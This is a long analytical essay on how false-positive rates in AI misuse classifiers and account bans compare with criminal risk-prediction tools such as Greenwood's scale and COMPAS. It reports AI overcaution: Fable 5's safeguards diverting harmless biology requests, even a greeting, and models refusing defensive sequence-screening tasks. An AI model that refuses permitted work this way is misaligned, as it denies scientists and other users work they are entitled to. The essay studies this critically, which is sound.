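OpenAI's GPT-4 did best overall, catching about 87 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagging 1.5 percent of the benign ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged 6.2 percent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5 percent, and NeMo, a filter from the chipmaker Nvidia, flagged 18.9 percent. The NeMo figure is very imprecise, with a margin of 14.4 points either way. Another filter, LLM Guard, flagged no benign prompts but missed nearly every harmful prompt that wasn't disguised.

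*RefusalBench* (2026) tested how often 19 models refuse biology questions. It first gave them 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven of the models refused only 9 to 73 percent of the time. A low refusal rate on legitimate research is less impressive when the model also answers questions it should refuse.

The models that Mariaccia and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The test also left out conversations and the monitors that big AI companies use internally, which outsiders can't access. The table shows the effect of these error rates at different base rates, with the detector from the invented example for comparison.

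| Share of users, conversations or messages that are misuse | Invented detector: flags that are right | Corll's formula: flags that are right | GPT-4: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% | 0.75% | 0.58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.08% | 0.06% |

Anthropic has a much lower false-positive rate for a narrower task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running in the background, it flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for the previous version. These percentages include correct flags, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05 percent. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attempt to get such help and the system caught 90 percent of them,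 18 percent of its flags would be right. That is far better than anything in the table at the same base rate, but most of the flags would still be wrong, and attempts to build weapons of mass destruction are presumably rarer than 1 in 10,000.

All of these tests score a message or a conversation. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) comes closer to scoring a person. It tests a detector for users who ask a model many questions in order to train a copy of it. The detector's suspicion score rises with long questions, words such as "explain", and the number of questions so far in the session. In 500 simulated sessions, each with a harmless user asking 50 questions, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of sessions at a threshold of 0.4, 1.3 percent at 0.5, and none at 0.6.

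The last result is weaker than it looks. Dai and Dong calculate that a harmless user can't score above 0.57 in 50 questions, so with a threshold of 0.6 the test could hardly have flagged one. The same calculation seems to rule out flagging anyone within 50 questions, yet they report catching copiers at about the fifth. Perhaps keywords can add more to the score than the calculation allows, but then harmless users could score above 0.57 too.

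Wrong flags are more likely in longer sessions. By the published formula, a long question containing "explain" would push a student's score past 0.6 if it came at about the 72nd question or later. Dai and Dong report no wrong flags among simulated students who asked 100 quick questions each, possibly because quick questions tend to be short. The score resets with every session, which weakens the detector. Dai and Dong leave a score for whole accounts to future work and warn that it would need careful calibration to keep wrong flags near zero.

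### Who gets the wrong flags

An average rate can be misleading because detection errors are not evenly distributed. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. When they triggered, the question went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

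For some users, this happened much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside companies' tests of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw it fall back to the weaker model on roughly 8 percent of tasks, most of them science questions. Vals AI reported that it refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Mike Famulare models the spread of diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. He reported that the safeguards switched him to the weaker model at the start of "essentially every session", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, and that even "Hello" could set them off. Something other than the word "hello", present in his account or his sessions every time, must have triggered the classifier.

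Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives. Two months later it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its tests. So the company was by then willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests that the launch version had diverted. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

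Anthropic's later figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic states that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, although they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. But here it defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes the benign requests it blocks on purpose as a safety margin. That distinction helps an engineer check whether the classifier works as designed, but a harmless user is blocked either way, and a system that counts flags would count both kinds of block.

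These problems come mostly from the added classifiers rather than the model. Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" in Fable 5 itself on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In *RefusalBench*, every refusal by an Anthropic model on the 15 control prompts came from a filter outside the model.

But models can also be overcautious about biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several models to screen 200 biological sequences for danger, which is a defensive task. Half were stand-ins for toxins and half were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. If someone counted these refusals as signs of misuse, they would soon flag a scientist doing safety work as dangerous.

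### From conversations to accounts

The more someone uses a service, the more chances the detector has to flag them wrongly. If it wrongly flags 1.2 percent of harmless conversations, as Corll's formula did, and assuming for now that conversations are independent, a harmless user has about a 30 percent chance (0.988^100) of getting through 100 conversations without a flag. About 70 percent of such users get at least one flag, and about 12 percent get three or more.

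| Harmless conversations | At least one flag | Three or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 70% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | More than 99.9% |

Even if a system wrongly flags only 0.05 percent of harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one flag. If flags never expire, a rule that restricts accounts after three flags would therefore eventually restrict nearly everyone who uses the service a lot.

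Three flags out of 100 conversations is weak evidence of misuse. If the rule restricted every misuser and 12 percent of harmless users, a restricted user's odds of being a misuser would be only about eight times higher than the average user's. If 1 in 10,000 users were a misuser, about 1 in 1,200 restricted users would be one.

Three flags in three conversations seem like much stronger evidence than one. A misuser whose conversations are all attacks is about 76 times likelier than a harmless user to be flagged in any given conversation. If the flags are independent, three in a row multiply the odds of misuse by 76 cubed, or more than 400,000. This would raise the probability of misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 98 percent. I suspect that reasoning like this is why waiting for three flags feels so safe, since one flag could be bad luck but three look like a pattern.

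### Why three flags aren't three pieces of evidence

Repeated flags form a pattern, but it may be a harmless one. Multiplying the probabilities of each flag only works if a harmless person's second flag is as unlikely as their first, and often it isn't. A virologist who asks about viral proteins on Monday will ask about them again on Tuesday. If the classifier mistook Monday's question for an attempt to make a weapon, it will probably make the same mistake on Tuesday. By Wednesday she has three flags, but the company knows no more about whether she is dangerous than it did on Monday. A security tester who keeps asking how to break into systems has the same problem.

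The second flag should multiply the odds that a person is a misuser by the chance that a misuser with one flag gets another, divided by the chance that a harmless person with one flag gets another. If both chances are 90 percent, the second flag multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent of harmless users are specialists, and that the detector flags 60 percent of their conversations and about 0.6 percent of other harmless users' conversations. The average flag rate is still 1.2 percent. After 100 conversations each, practically all of the specialists have three or more flags, as do about 2.3 percent of the ordinary users. Overall, about 3.3 percent of harmless users reach three flags, compared with 12 percent when the flags were independent.

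So correlation reduces the number of harmless people who reach the limit, because a few people receive so many of the flags. But it makes things much worse for those few. The specialists are 1 percent of the harmless users and about 30 percent of the harmless users who reach three flags. Raising the limit doesn't help them. If the company waits for ten flags instead of three, it will spare nearly all of the ordinary users, whose flags come from bad luck, but it will still restrict nearly every specialist, because the detector makes the same mistake about them every time.

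There is some direct evidence that flags cluster, though it isn't about misuse. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for worrying behavior in an AI's replies, such as claiming to be conscious or urging a lonely user to stay. In 705 conversations, most kinds of behavior were 3.6 to 7.3 times likelier than average right after a reply that showed the same behavior. The conversations were from a study of people with signs of delusion, so the exact numbers won't apply elsewhere. Some of the clustering was presumably real repetition, since a model that claims to have feelings once may well do it again.

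But repeated flags can also come from a writing style. When Akpinar and colleagues used an AI judge on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, it flagged 26.7 percent of the replies for claiming to have a body. About 77 percent of the flagged replies contained stage directions between asterisks, as is common in role-play, compared with 25 percent of the others. The researchers aren't sure whether the judge was wrong. If it was, someone who enjoys role-play would collect flags in every session. The researchers warn against using their detections to judge specific users.

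Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse when they come for different reasons. The virologist's work explains any number of flags about viruses, but not a flag about stolen credit cards. A company could count all the flags with the same likely cause as one, then ask whether that cause is innocent. To do this, it would need to know why the detector flagged each request, not just how many it flagged.

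### Counting flags or measuring their share

The obvious way to correct for heavy use is to look at the share of a person's activity that draws flags, instead of the number of flags. EU rules for online platforms also require companies to consider this proportion in some cases. Someone with 12 flags in 1,000 conversations has four times as many flags as someone with three flags in four conversations. But the first person's share is 1.2 percent, which is what a harmless person should expect in the example above, while the second person's is 75 percent.

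The share of a user's conversations that are flagged also has problems. It is unstable when a user has few conversations, so a new user with one flag in two conversations has a share of 50 percent. It can also hide serious misuse. A person who spends most of the year asking for recipes and then asks for help with a nerve agent has a tiny share, even though the recipes don't make that request any safer.

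Corll criticizes averages within one conversation for a related reason. If every message gets the same suspicion score, the average stays the same however long the conversation gets, so twenty suspicious messages look no worse than one. Corll's formula starts with the score of the worst message, adds as much as 0.45 depending on the share of messages that look suspicious, and adds more if they look suspicious in different ways. In one example, all four messages match a pattern worth 0.5, which brings the total to 0.95. That is above the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though no single message would have reached it.

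The combined score is better than a plain count or share because one very bad message still matters and a long harmless history can't push the score up. The extra points for variety also fit the idea that different kinds of flag are better evidence than repeats. But adding points for persistence makes sense only if persistence is suspicious. It isn't for the virologist or the role-player, whose share and combined score will both be high for as long as they continue their research or role-play.

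A company could compare such users with others in the same line of work. If virologists typically set off the detector in 60 percent of their conversations, a virologist at 60 percent isn't unusual. The company would need to know who is a virologist, which is one argument for the verification programs described earlier. The comparison also puts the user into another statistical class, although this one works in their favor.

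### When a restriction is worth its mistakes

A mostly wrong flag might still justify doing something. People leave a building when the fire alarm goes off, even though most alarms are false, because leaving costs little and a fire could kill them. The same reasoning gives a rule for restricting accounts. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, H the harm that a misuser would do, e the share of that harm that the restriction prevents, and C the cost of restricting a harmless person. The restriction does more good than harm, on average, when:

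p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

In the invented example, p, the share of flagged users who are misusers, is about 8.3 percent. Restricting all 108,990 flagged users would restrict 99,990 harmless people. If a restriction prevents half of the harm, this would prevent the equivalent of 4,500 people's misuse, or one person's misuse for about every 22 harmless people restricted. The rule therefore supports the restrictions only if H, the harm from one misuser, is more than about 22 times C, the loss to one harmless person. The rule gives no weight to what the misusers lose.

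The figure of 22 depends on e, and C depends heavily on what the company does to the account. The table uses invented costs, in arbitrary units, for three responses to a flag.

| Response | p | C | e | H must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filters for a week | 8.3% | 2 | 0.3 | 74 |
| Permanent ban | 8.3% | 100 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Permanent ban after a review, with 90% of cases right | 90% | 100 | 0.5 | 22 |

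If the typical misuser would do 500 units of harm, the filters are justified but an immediate ban isn't. The ban prevents more harm than the filters, but it also harms each harmless person fifty times as much as they do, and eleven harmless people are banned for every misuser.

Even when a ban passes the test, it may not be the best choice, because it should be judged by how much it adds to the milder measure, the filters. Here the ban prevents an extra 20 percent of the harm at an extra cost of 98, so it is better than the filters only when H is more than about 5,400.

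Given the last row, a flag seems better used as a reason to look than as a reason to act. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar in their software. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one instead of refusing it. In one version, about 10 percent of traffic went to the second classifier, which would be far too much to block but is a reasonable amount to check again. Human reviewers could do the same for accounts. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 108,990 flags, the work would take about 9,000 hours, or roughly a year for five people. That seems affordable for a company with 100 million users, at least if its bans are permanent.

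When the possible harm is a catastrophe, a very small p may be enough. Anthropic used this argument for Fable 5's biology classifier. It judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic. The argument reasonably supports sending individual requests to a weaker but still capable model, as Anthropic did. C was fairly low for someone asking about lab results, but much higher for a professional biologist, who Anthropic says still can't use Fable 5 for research.

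If H is set too high, the rule would allow a company to ban every biologist. H should be the harm that a typical misuser in the flagged group would do, counting the many who would fail, rather than the worst harm anyone could do with the model.

A company should also use the value of p for the kind of user in question. If the detector flags virologists and people seeking weapons equally often, a flag on a virologist's account doesn't change p. If p is 1 in 10,000 and a ban prevents half of the harm, H would have to be about 20,000 times C to justify the ban, instead of 22 times.

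Outsiders can't check any of this because they don't know p. A company could estimate it by having people review a random sample of flagged accounts, though the reviewers would sometimes misjudge what a user intended. Published research is also thin. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on using language models to detect and investigate fraud. None of them reported calibration, which is whether, for example, 80 percent of the cases that a system scores at 0.8 really are fraud. Without that information, a score of 0.8 can't be used as p.

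The value of e is probably the easiest to overestimate, since banned users may open new accounts or switch to another company's model. If half of the banned misusers come back and half of the rest go elsewhere, e is at most a quarter, and H must be more than 44 times C. If only one misuser in twenty is stopped, H must be more than 222 times C. Harmless people who are banned still lose about as much, since they may be less willing than misusers to evade a ban and may have years of work in the old account.

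The people who could do the most damage may also be the best at getting around a ban, so e could be lowest where H is highest. However, going elsewhere is less useful if only one company's model can give dangerous help. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If Anthropic is right, keeping that user away from the model would prevent much more harm than banning someone for writing spam, which almost any model can do. The user's access to a weaker model would also matter less, so the company might get most of the benefit without closing the account.

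## How well statistics have predicted offending

A misuse detector judges messages that a user has already sent. A company that restricts the whole account is also predicting what the user will send next, and AI companies don't publish how often such predictions are right. Criminologists have tested similar predictions about prisoners, and the method they have argued about most is probably Greenwood's seven-point scale.

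### Seven yes-or-no questions

Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982) presented the scale in a RAND report also called *Selective Incapacitation*. RAND had surveyed more than 2,100 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas. Each man marked on a calendar which months he had been free in the one or two years before his arrest, and reported how many crimes of each type he had committed in those months. The researchers turned the answers into yearly crime rates.

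Among the men who reported any robberies, half had committed fewer than five a year, while the most active tenth had each committed more than 87. Among those who reported burglaries, half had committed fewer than six a year, and the most active tenth had each committed more than 230. Officials who could tell these men apart would prevent more robberies by imprisoning one very active robber for a year than by imprisoning 18 ordinary ones for a year each.

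Greenwood and Abrahamse looked for traits that went with high rates among the 781 men convicted of robbery or burglary whose rates they could calculate. They chose seven, each worth one point:

1. an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
2. more than half of the previous two years spent behind bars
3. a conviction before the age of 16
4. time in a state juvenile facility
5. heroin or barbiturate use in the previous two years
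6. heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile
7. a job for less than half of the previous two years

They predicted a low rate of offending for men with zero or one point, a medium rate for those with two or three, and a high rate for those with four or more.

A previous prison term didn't make the list, since 26 percent of the men who had served one were high-rate offenders, compared with 24 percent of those who hadn't. Earlier felony convictions of any type also made no significant difference. This is a problem for three-strikes laws, which rely on counting convictions. But everyone in the survey was already incarcerated, and a long record may distinguish prisoners from the public much better than it distinguishes them from each other.

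To estimate how much crime longer sentences would prevent, Greenwood and Abrahamse used a standard model. Suppose an offender at liberty commits λ crimes a year. Each crime has a chance q of leading to a conviction, a conviction has a chance J of leading to confinement, and the average term is S years. The share of his crimes that he still commits is then:

1 ÷ (1 + λ × q × J × S)

An offender who commits ten crimes a year when free, with a 3 percent chance of conviction for each crime, a 50 percent chance of prison for each conviction and two-year terms, is free 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 percent, of the time, so prison prevents 23 percent of his crimes. If he commits 30 crimes a year when free, prison prevents 47 percent.

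In California, robbers with a high score reported committing about 31 robberies a year on average, and those with a low score about two. Greenwood and Abrahamse calculated that the state could cut robbery by 15 percent, with 5 percent fewer robbers behind bars, by holding high scorers longer and releasing low scorers sooner. Achieving the same cut with longer terms for every robber would have required 25 percent more prisoners. But the plan depended on the state having many very active robbers. In Texas, where prisoners reported committing far fewer crimes, even a 10 percent cut would have required 30 percent more robbers behind bars.

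### Four percent or 56 percent

Greenwood and Abrahamse reported that the scale labelled 51 percent of the men correctly and that only 4 percent were low-rate men labelled high-rate. But von Hirsch and Gottfredson calculated from the same report that 56 percent of the high-rate labels were wrong, and that 16 percent of the men labelled low-rate or medium-rate were in fact high-rate.

The figures differ mainly because the 4 percent is a share of all the men, while the scale labelled only 29 percent of them high-rate. The 4 percent also leaves out medium-rate men who were labelled high-rate, another 10 percent of all the men. Counting both groups, 14 of every 29 high-rate labels were wrong, or 48 percent. Auerhahn (2000), in *Dangerousness and Incapacitation*, calls reporting the errors as 4 percent "disingenuous" because the medium-rate men would have received the same long sentences.

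Most of the remaining gap comes from a change of definition. Greenwood and Abrahamse first defined high-rate offenders as the most active quarter, but in the table with the 4 percent figure, 28 percent of offenders counted as high-rate. Visher reports in *The Rand Inmate Survey* that, according to Abrahamse, the change was meant to make the number of high-rate offenders match the number labeled high-rate. A looser definition also makes more of the labels correct.

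The false-positive rate in the modern sense, calculated from the same report, was about 22 percent, and the scale correctly identified about 54 percent of the high-rate men. That is respectable for seven questions, but a poor basis for adding years to someone's sentence. Greenwood and Abrahamse anticipated this objection, arguing that judges already make predictions and are worse at it. When they treated the men's actual sentences as predictions, only 42 percent matched the offending rates. But judges also base sentences on the seriousness of the crime, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them.

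### Whether the scale predicted anything

Von Hirsch and Gottfredson made the more basic objection that the study contained no predictions. Testing a prediction means recording people's traits and finding out later what they did. Greenwood and Abrahamse took both the traits and the crimes from one questionnaire about the past. They then measured the scale's accuracy on the same men whose answers they had used to build it. A scale usually does worse on new people because some of the patterns in the original group are due to chance. Greenwood expected a smaller drop in accuracy than usual because he had given every item one point instead of fitting the weights to the data.

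The answers may also be wrong. Some men may have exaggerated to look tough, and others may have hidden crimes. Visher found that about 28 percent of the convicted robbers denied committing any robberies in the period, and about 30 percent of the convicted burglars denied any burglaries. A few had perhaps confused the two crimes, or pleaded guilty to something they hadn't done.

A court couldn't rely on such a questionnaire anyway, because few prisoners will admit to teenage heroin use once they know that admitting it can add years to a sentence. The court would need official records instead. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson cite a 1983 lecture by Jan and Marcia Chaiken, who had worked on the same survey and found that for five of the seven items, the official data either didn't exist or didn't predict offending.

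Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, later tested the scale against what people did after their release. They obtained the arrest records of about 200 of the California men, all of whom had left prison at least two years earlier. They measured how far the scale improved on chance, where 0 percent means no better than random labels and 100 percent means the best result possible given how many men it labels high-rate. The scale scored 39 percent against the California prisoners' self-reports and 24 percent against later arrests. A shortened version scored 20 percent on about 2,700 young men who had left California's youth institutions.

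The differences between the groups shrank too. In the survey, robbers with a high score had reported committing about four times as many robberies as the others. After the men were released, police arrested those with high scores only 1.4 times as often as the rest.

Changes in the men's behavior may explain part of this but not all of it, because even in the period that the questionnaire covered, men with high scores had only 1.3 times as many arrests as the other men. Either they had exaggerated their crimes, or they were better at getting away with them. If their answers were true, each of their crimes had a 1 to 2 percent chance of leading to arrest, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other men. Greenwood and Turner couldn't tell which explanation was right, and concluded that they had neither confirmed nor refuted the original study.

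If the most active offenders are harder to catch, a system that relies on records will tend to find the clumsy ones. This could easily happen with AI accounts, since someone who knows how to disguise a harmful request may have a cleaner record than a curious teenager who types it plainly.

### The same scale on other prisoners

Visher rebuilt the scale from the original answers. Overall, its labels were correct for 45 percent of the men it labelled high-rate and 76 percent of those it labelled low-rate, but the results differed a lot by state and crime.

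| Group | Low-rate labels that were right | High-rate labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| California robbers | 93% | 40% |
| Michigan robbers | 78% | 41% |
| Texas robbers | 69% | 52% |
| California burglars | 84% | 48% |
| Michigan burglars | 74% | 34% |
| Texas burglars | 68% | 61% |

Some of this variation is because the fixed cutoff of four points labelled very different shares of men as high-rate in each state. But the items also worked unevenly, together explaining 20 percent of the variation in robbery rates in California, 8 percent in Michigan and 5 percent in Texas. In Michigan, at least a quarter of the men labelled high-rate had reported none of the crimes in question. Only drug use was linked to offending in all three states.

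The item on earlier convictions for the same crime also partly recorded whom judges had already chosen to send to prison. The researchers took this information from prison files, which they didn't have for men in local jails, so they gave every jail inmate a zero.

Visher also estimated a smaller fall in crime than Greenwood and Abrahamse had. They had considered a harsher version of the policy, under which predicted high-rate robbers would serve eight years and all others one year in jail, and calculated that it could cut California's robberies by 20 percent. Visher used their published numbers and got about 13 percent. She thought any departure from the model's assumptions would probably lower the figure further.

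Auerhahn (1999), in *Selective Incapacitation and the Problem of Prediction*, repeated the study on a representative sample of 2,188 California prisoners and judged the scale extremely poor in both reliability and validity. Her dissertation reports that the scale labelled 60 percent of these prisoners correctly, compared with 51 percent in the original study, but 64 percent of its high-rate labels were wrong. That share was high partly because high-rate offenders made up only 16 percent of this sample, compared with 28 percent in Greenwood and Abrahamse's published table.

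Overall accuracy is a bad guide to how well a scale predicts offending. Since 53 percent of Auerhahn's prisoners were low-rate offenders, someone who labelled every prisoner low-rate would have been right 53 percent of the time. In Visher's reanalysis, the same rule would have been right 51 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the scale. The problem is far worse for AI misuse. If one user in 10,000 were a misuser, a detector that never flagged anyone would be more than 99.9 percent accurate.

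The scale was much better at identifying people who offended at a low rate. In Auerhahn's sample, 88 percent of those it labelled low-rate were correctly labelled, and only about one in 40 was high-rate. She suggests using such scales to decide whom to release, for example when a court orders a prison to reduce overcrowding. An AI company could likewise use a risk score to decide whose restrictions to lift early. It would have to check that misuse was rarer among the accounts it chose than among restricted accounts in general. Otherwise, the low-risk label could look accurate just because most restricted users were harmless.

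Other tests were also discouraging. Decker and Salert (1986), in *Predicting the Career Criminal*, applied a version of the scale to 10,769 prisoners across the United States. Three of the seven items concern earlier time behind bars, so the scale would necessarily give first-time prisoners lower scores. Among those with at least one earlier incarceration, it only weakly predicted how many they had. This test also compared scores with past records rather than later offending, and incarcerations are a crude measure of crimes. *Classification, Prediction, and Criminal Justice Policy* (1990) instead tracked 2,454 California men from the early 1960s to 1989. It found only modest predictive validity, too little to justify selective incapacitation.

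### COMPAS and race

Later tools are more elaborate than Greenwood's scale. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed COMPAS, which rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 using criminal records and a long questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. The table counts a score of 5 or more as a flag.

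| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged people who were charged | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those charged whom the tool missed | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica and Northpointe's researchers both correctly described the same results. ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because, among defendants who were not charged again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe's Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged people in each group were later charged again.

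Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the apparent reoffending rate by about a quarter. The figures in the first two rows of the table are therefore too high, and fewer flags were right than either side thought. The error does not affect the last two rows, which caused the controversy.

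### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Northpointe couldn't have satisfied both sides by adjusting the tool. The reason follows from the odds formula for flags. As before, let b be a group's base rate, d the share of its reoffenders that the tool catches, f its false-positive rate, and p the chance that a flag is right. Rearranging the formula gives:

f = d × [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a tool can't be equally accurate in every way for two groups with different offending rates. If its flags are right equally often in both groups (the same p), it can't also flag the same share of offenders (d) and the same share of non-offenders (f) in each, unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody.

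Suppose 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would reoffend. In both groups, a tool catches 70 percent of reoffenders, and 60 percent of its flags are right. Its false-positive rate is then 47 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. Its designers could lower the first group's rate to 20 percent while keeping its flags equally reliable, but the tool would then catch only 30 percent of that group's reoffenders.

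Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a companion theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three reasonable conditions for scoring people in two groups. The first is that scores match actual reoffending rates in each group, so that 60 percent of the people with a score of 60 percent reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

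A short version of the argument goes as follows. If the scores are accurate in the first sense, a group's average score must equal its base rate b. Call the average score of reoffenders R and that of everyone else N. Then:

b × R + (1 − b) × N = b

which is the same as:

N = b × (1 − R + N)

If R and N are the same in both groups but b differs, this can hold for both groups only if N is 0 and R is 1. Every reoffender then has a score of 100 percent and everyone else has a score of zero, which is perfect prediction.

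AI companies face the same choice. If misuse is more common among accounts in one country than in another, a company can make its flags equally reliable in both. But harmless users in the first country will then be wrongly flagged more often, unless the company misses more of the misusers there. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that its flags are equally reliable in both countries, even if a harmless user rightly objects that people like her are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

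### How accurate the tools are now

Greenwood's figures are more than forty years old, but newer tools don't seem dramatically better. *The Predictive Performance of Criminal Risk Assessment Tools Used at Sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of 11 common tools, covering 597,665 people. Most of the studies reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. A coin flip would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, which Fazel and colleagues describe as poor to moderate.

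The results that Greenwood and Abrahamse published imply an AUC of about 0.73 for separating high-rate offenders from the rest. Comparing this with the modern figures favors their scale, because they tested it on the same men they had used to build it, while the modern figures come from new people. Most modern tools also predict whether someone will reoffend rather than how often. Still, a range that tops out at 0.75 suggests that a shortage of questions or computing power isn't the main difficulty, probably because much of what leads to a crime happens after someone fills in the form.

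Fazel and colleagues also found that tools tended to look better in small studies and in studies whose authors included the tool's developers. Most studies didn't report false positives and false negatives. A court that knows only the AUC can't tell how many of the people above its threshold would never have reoffended, because that also depends on the threshold and the base rate. The AUC that an AI company advertises for a detector has the same limitation.

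### Arrests and missing outcomes

Nearly all of these studies count arrests, charges or convictions, because no complete record of crimes exists. They therefore miss people who reoffend without being caught, and they can count people whom the police arrested by mistake. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behavior. A tool built from arrest records will then rate them as riskier, and a test that counts later arrests will appear to confirm the rating. Some of the gap between the base rates in Broward County may have arisen this way, though the records alone can't show how much.

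AI companies could easily make this mistake in a purer form, by scoring accounts on their past flags and then checking whether accounts with high scores get more flags later. If a virologist's ordinary work kept setting off the classifier, her high score would count as a correct prediction. To avoid this, the company would need a separate judgement of what she was doing, preferably from reviewers who didn't know her score.

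Greenwood's survey left out everyone who hadn't been caught. In California, a robber had less than a 3 percent chance of being locked up for any given robbery. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson compare the method to studying a town's drug habits by interviewing only addicts in treatment centers. Greenwood answered that there was no evidence of a significant group of offenders who escaped arrest altogether. But the sample can be misleading even if everyone gets caught eventually. Someone who commits 50 robberies a year risks arrest far more often than someone who commits one, so a survey of prisoners will probably include too many frequent robbers.

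Researchers can check a tool's forecasts only for people whom judges released, because nobody can see what confined people would have done if free. A tool that predicts well for the released group could still predict badly for people who stayed confined.

Bans leave the same gap in a company's data. The company could fill part of it by leaving a random sample of flagged accounts unrestricted and having people review their later activity. That would be reasonable for suspected spammers but reckless for suspected weapons builders. Courts can hardly release prisoners at random to learn whether they reoffend, but changes in the law and orders to reduce overcrowding have sometimes freed people whom officials would otherwise have kept confined.

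## What happened under three-strikes laws and when prisoners were released

False positives stay hidden among the people who are confined, but the public hears about it when officials release someone who then kills. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes two such cases from Albany County, New York. Police arrested one man for a fatal stabbing within a month of his release, and another for beating his partner to death about a year after he left a mental hospital. In 1974 a local newspaper argued that officials who couldn't recognize dangerous people shouldn't decide whom to release. It couldn't have reported on the harmless patients who were still confined, because nobody knew which ones they were.

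Researchers can start to count them when a court or a new law releases a whole class of people at once.

### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom was a prisoner in New York when officials moved him to a secure hospital for mentally ill convicts. The state kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this had denied him equal protection of the law, and New York had to move 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary civil hospitals.

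Officials had considered these patients some of the most dangerous in the state and had held them for 14 years on average. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed them for about four and a half years. Only 20 percent assaulted anyone in that time, even counting attacks that caused no injury, and 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. If their detention was a prediction of violence, it was wrong about roughly four patients in five. But many of them spent some or all of the follow-up period in civil hospitals, where staff could still watch them.

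The two researchers also looked closely at 98 patients whom the civil hospitals later released. Police arrested 20 of them, but arrests were a poor measure of danger. Half of the resulting convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy, while some patients who attacked people went back to a hospital without being arrested. So the researchers counted violent acts instead and found that 14 patients had committed one. Only seven of those 14 had been arrested for it.

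The traits that best predicted this violence were being under 50 and scoring at least 5 out of 15 on a criminal history scale, which covered juvenile record, earlier arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original crime. The table counts patients with both traits as flagged.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 59 | 62 |
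| Total | 14 | 84 | 98 |

The rule flagged 79 percent of the violent patients, and the patients it flagged were about six times as likely to be violent as the rest. That is impressive for a rule based on only two traits, although the researchers, like Greenwood, tested it on the same people they had used to build it. Even so, 69 percent of its flags were wrong. It made 25 false positives and three false negatives, a total of 28 mistakes, while predicting that none of the 98 patients would be violent would have produced only 14.

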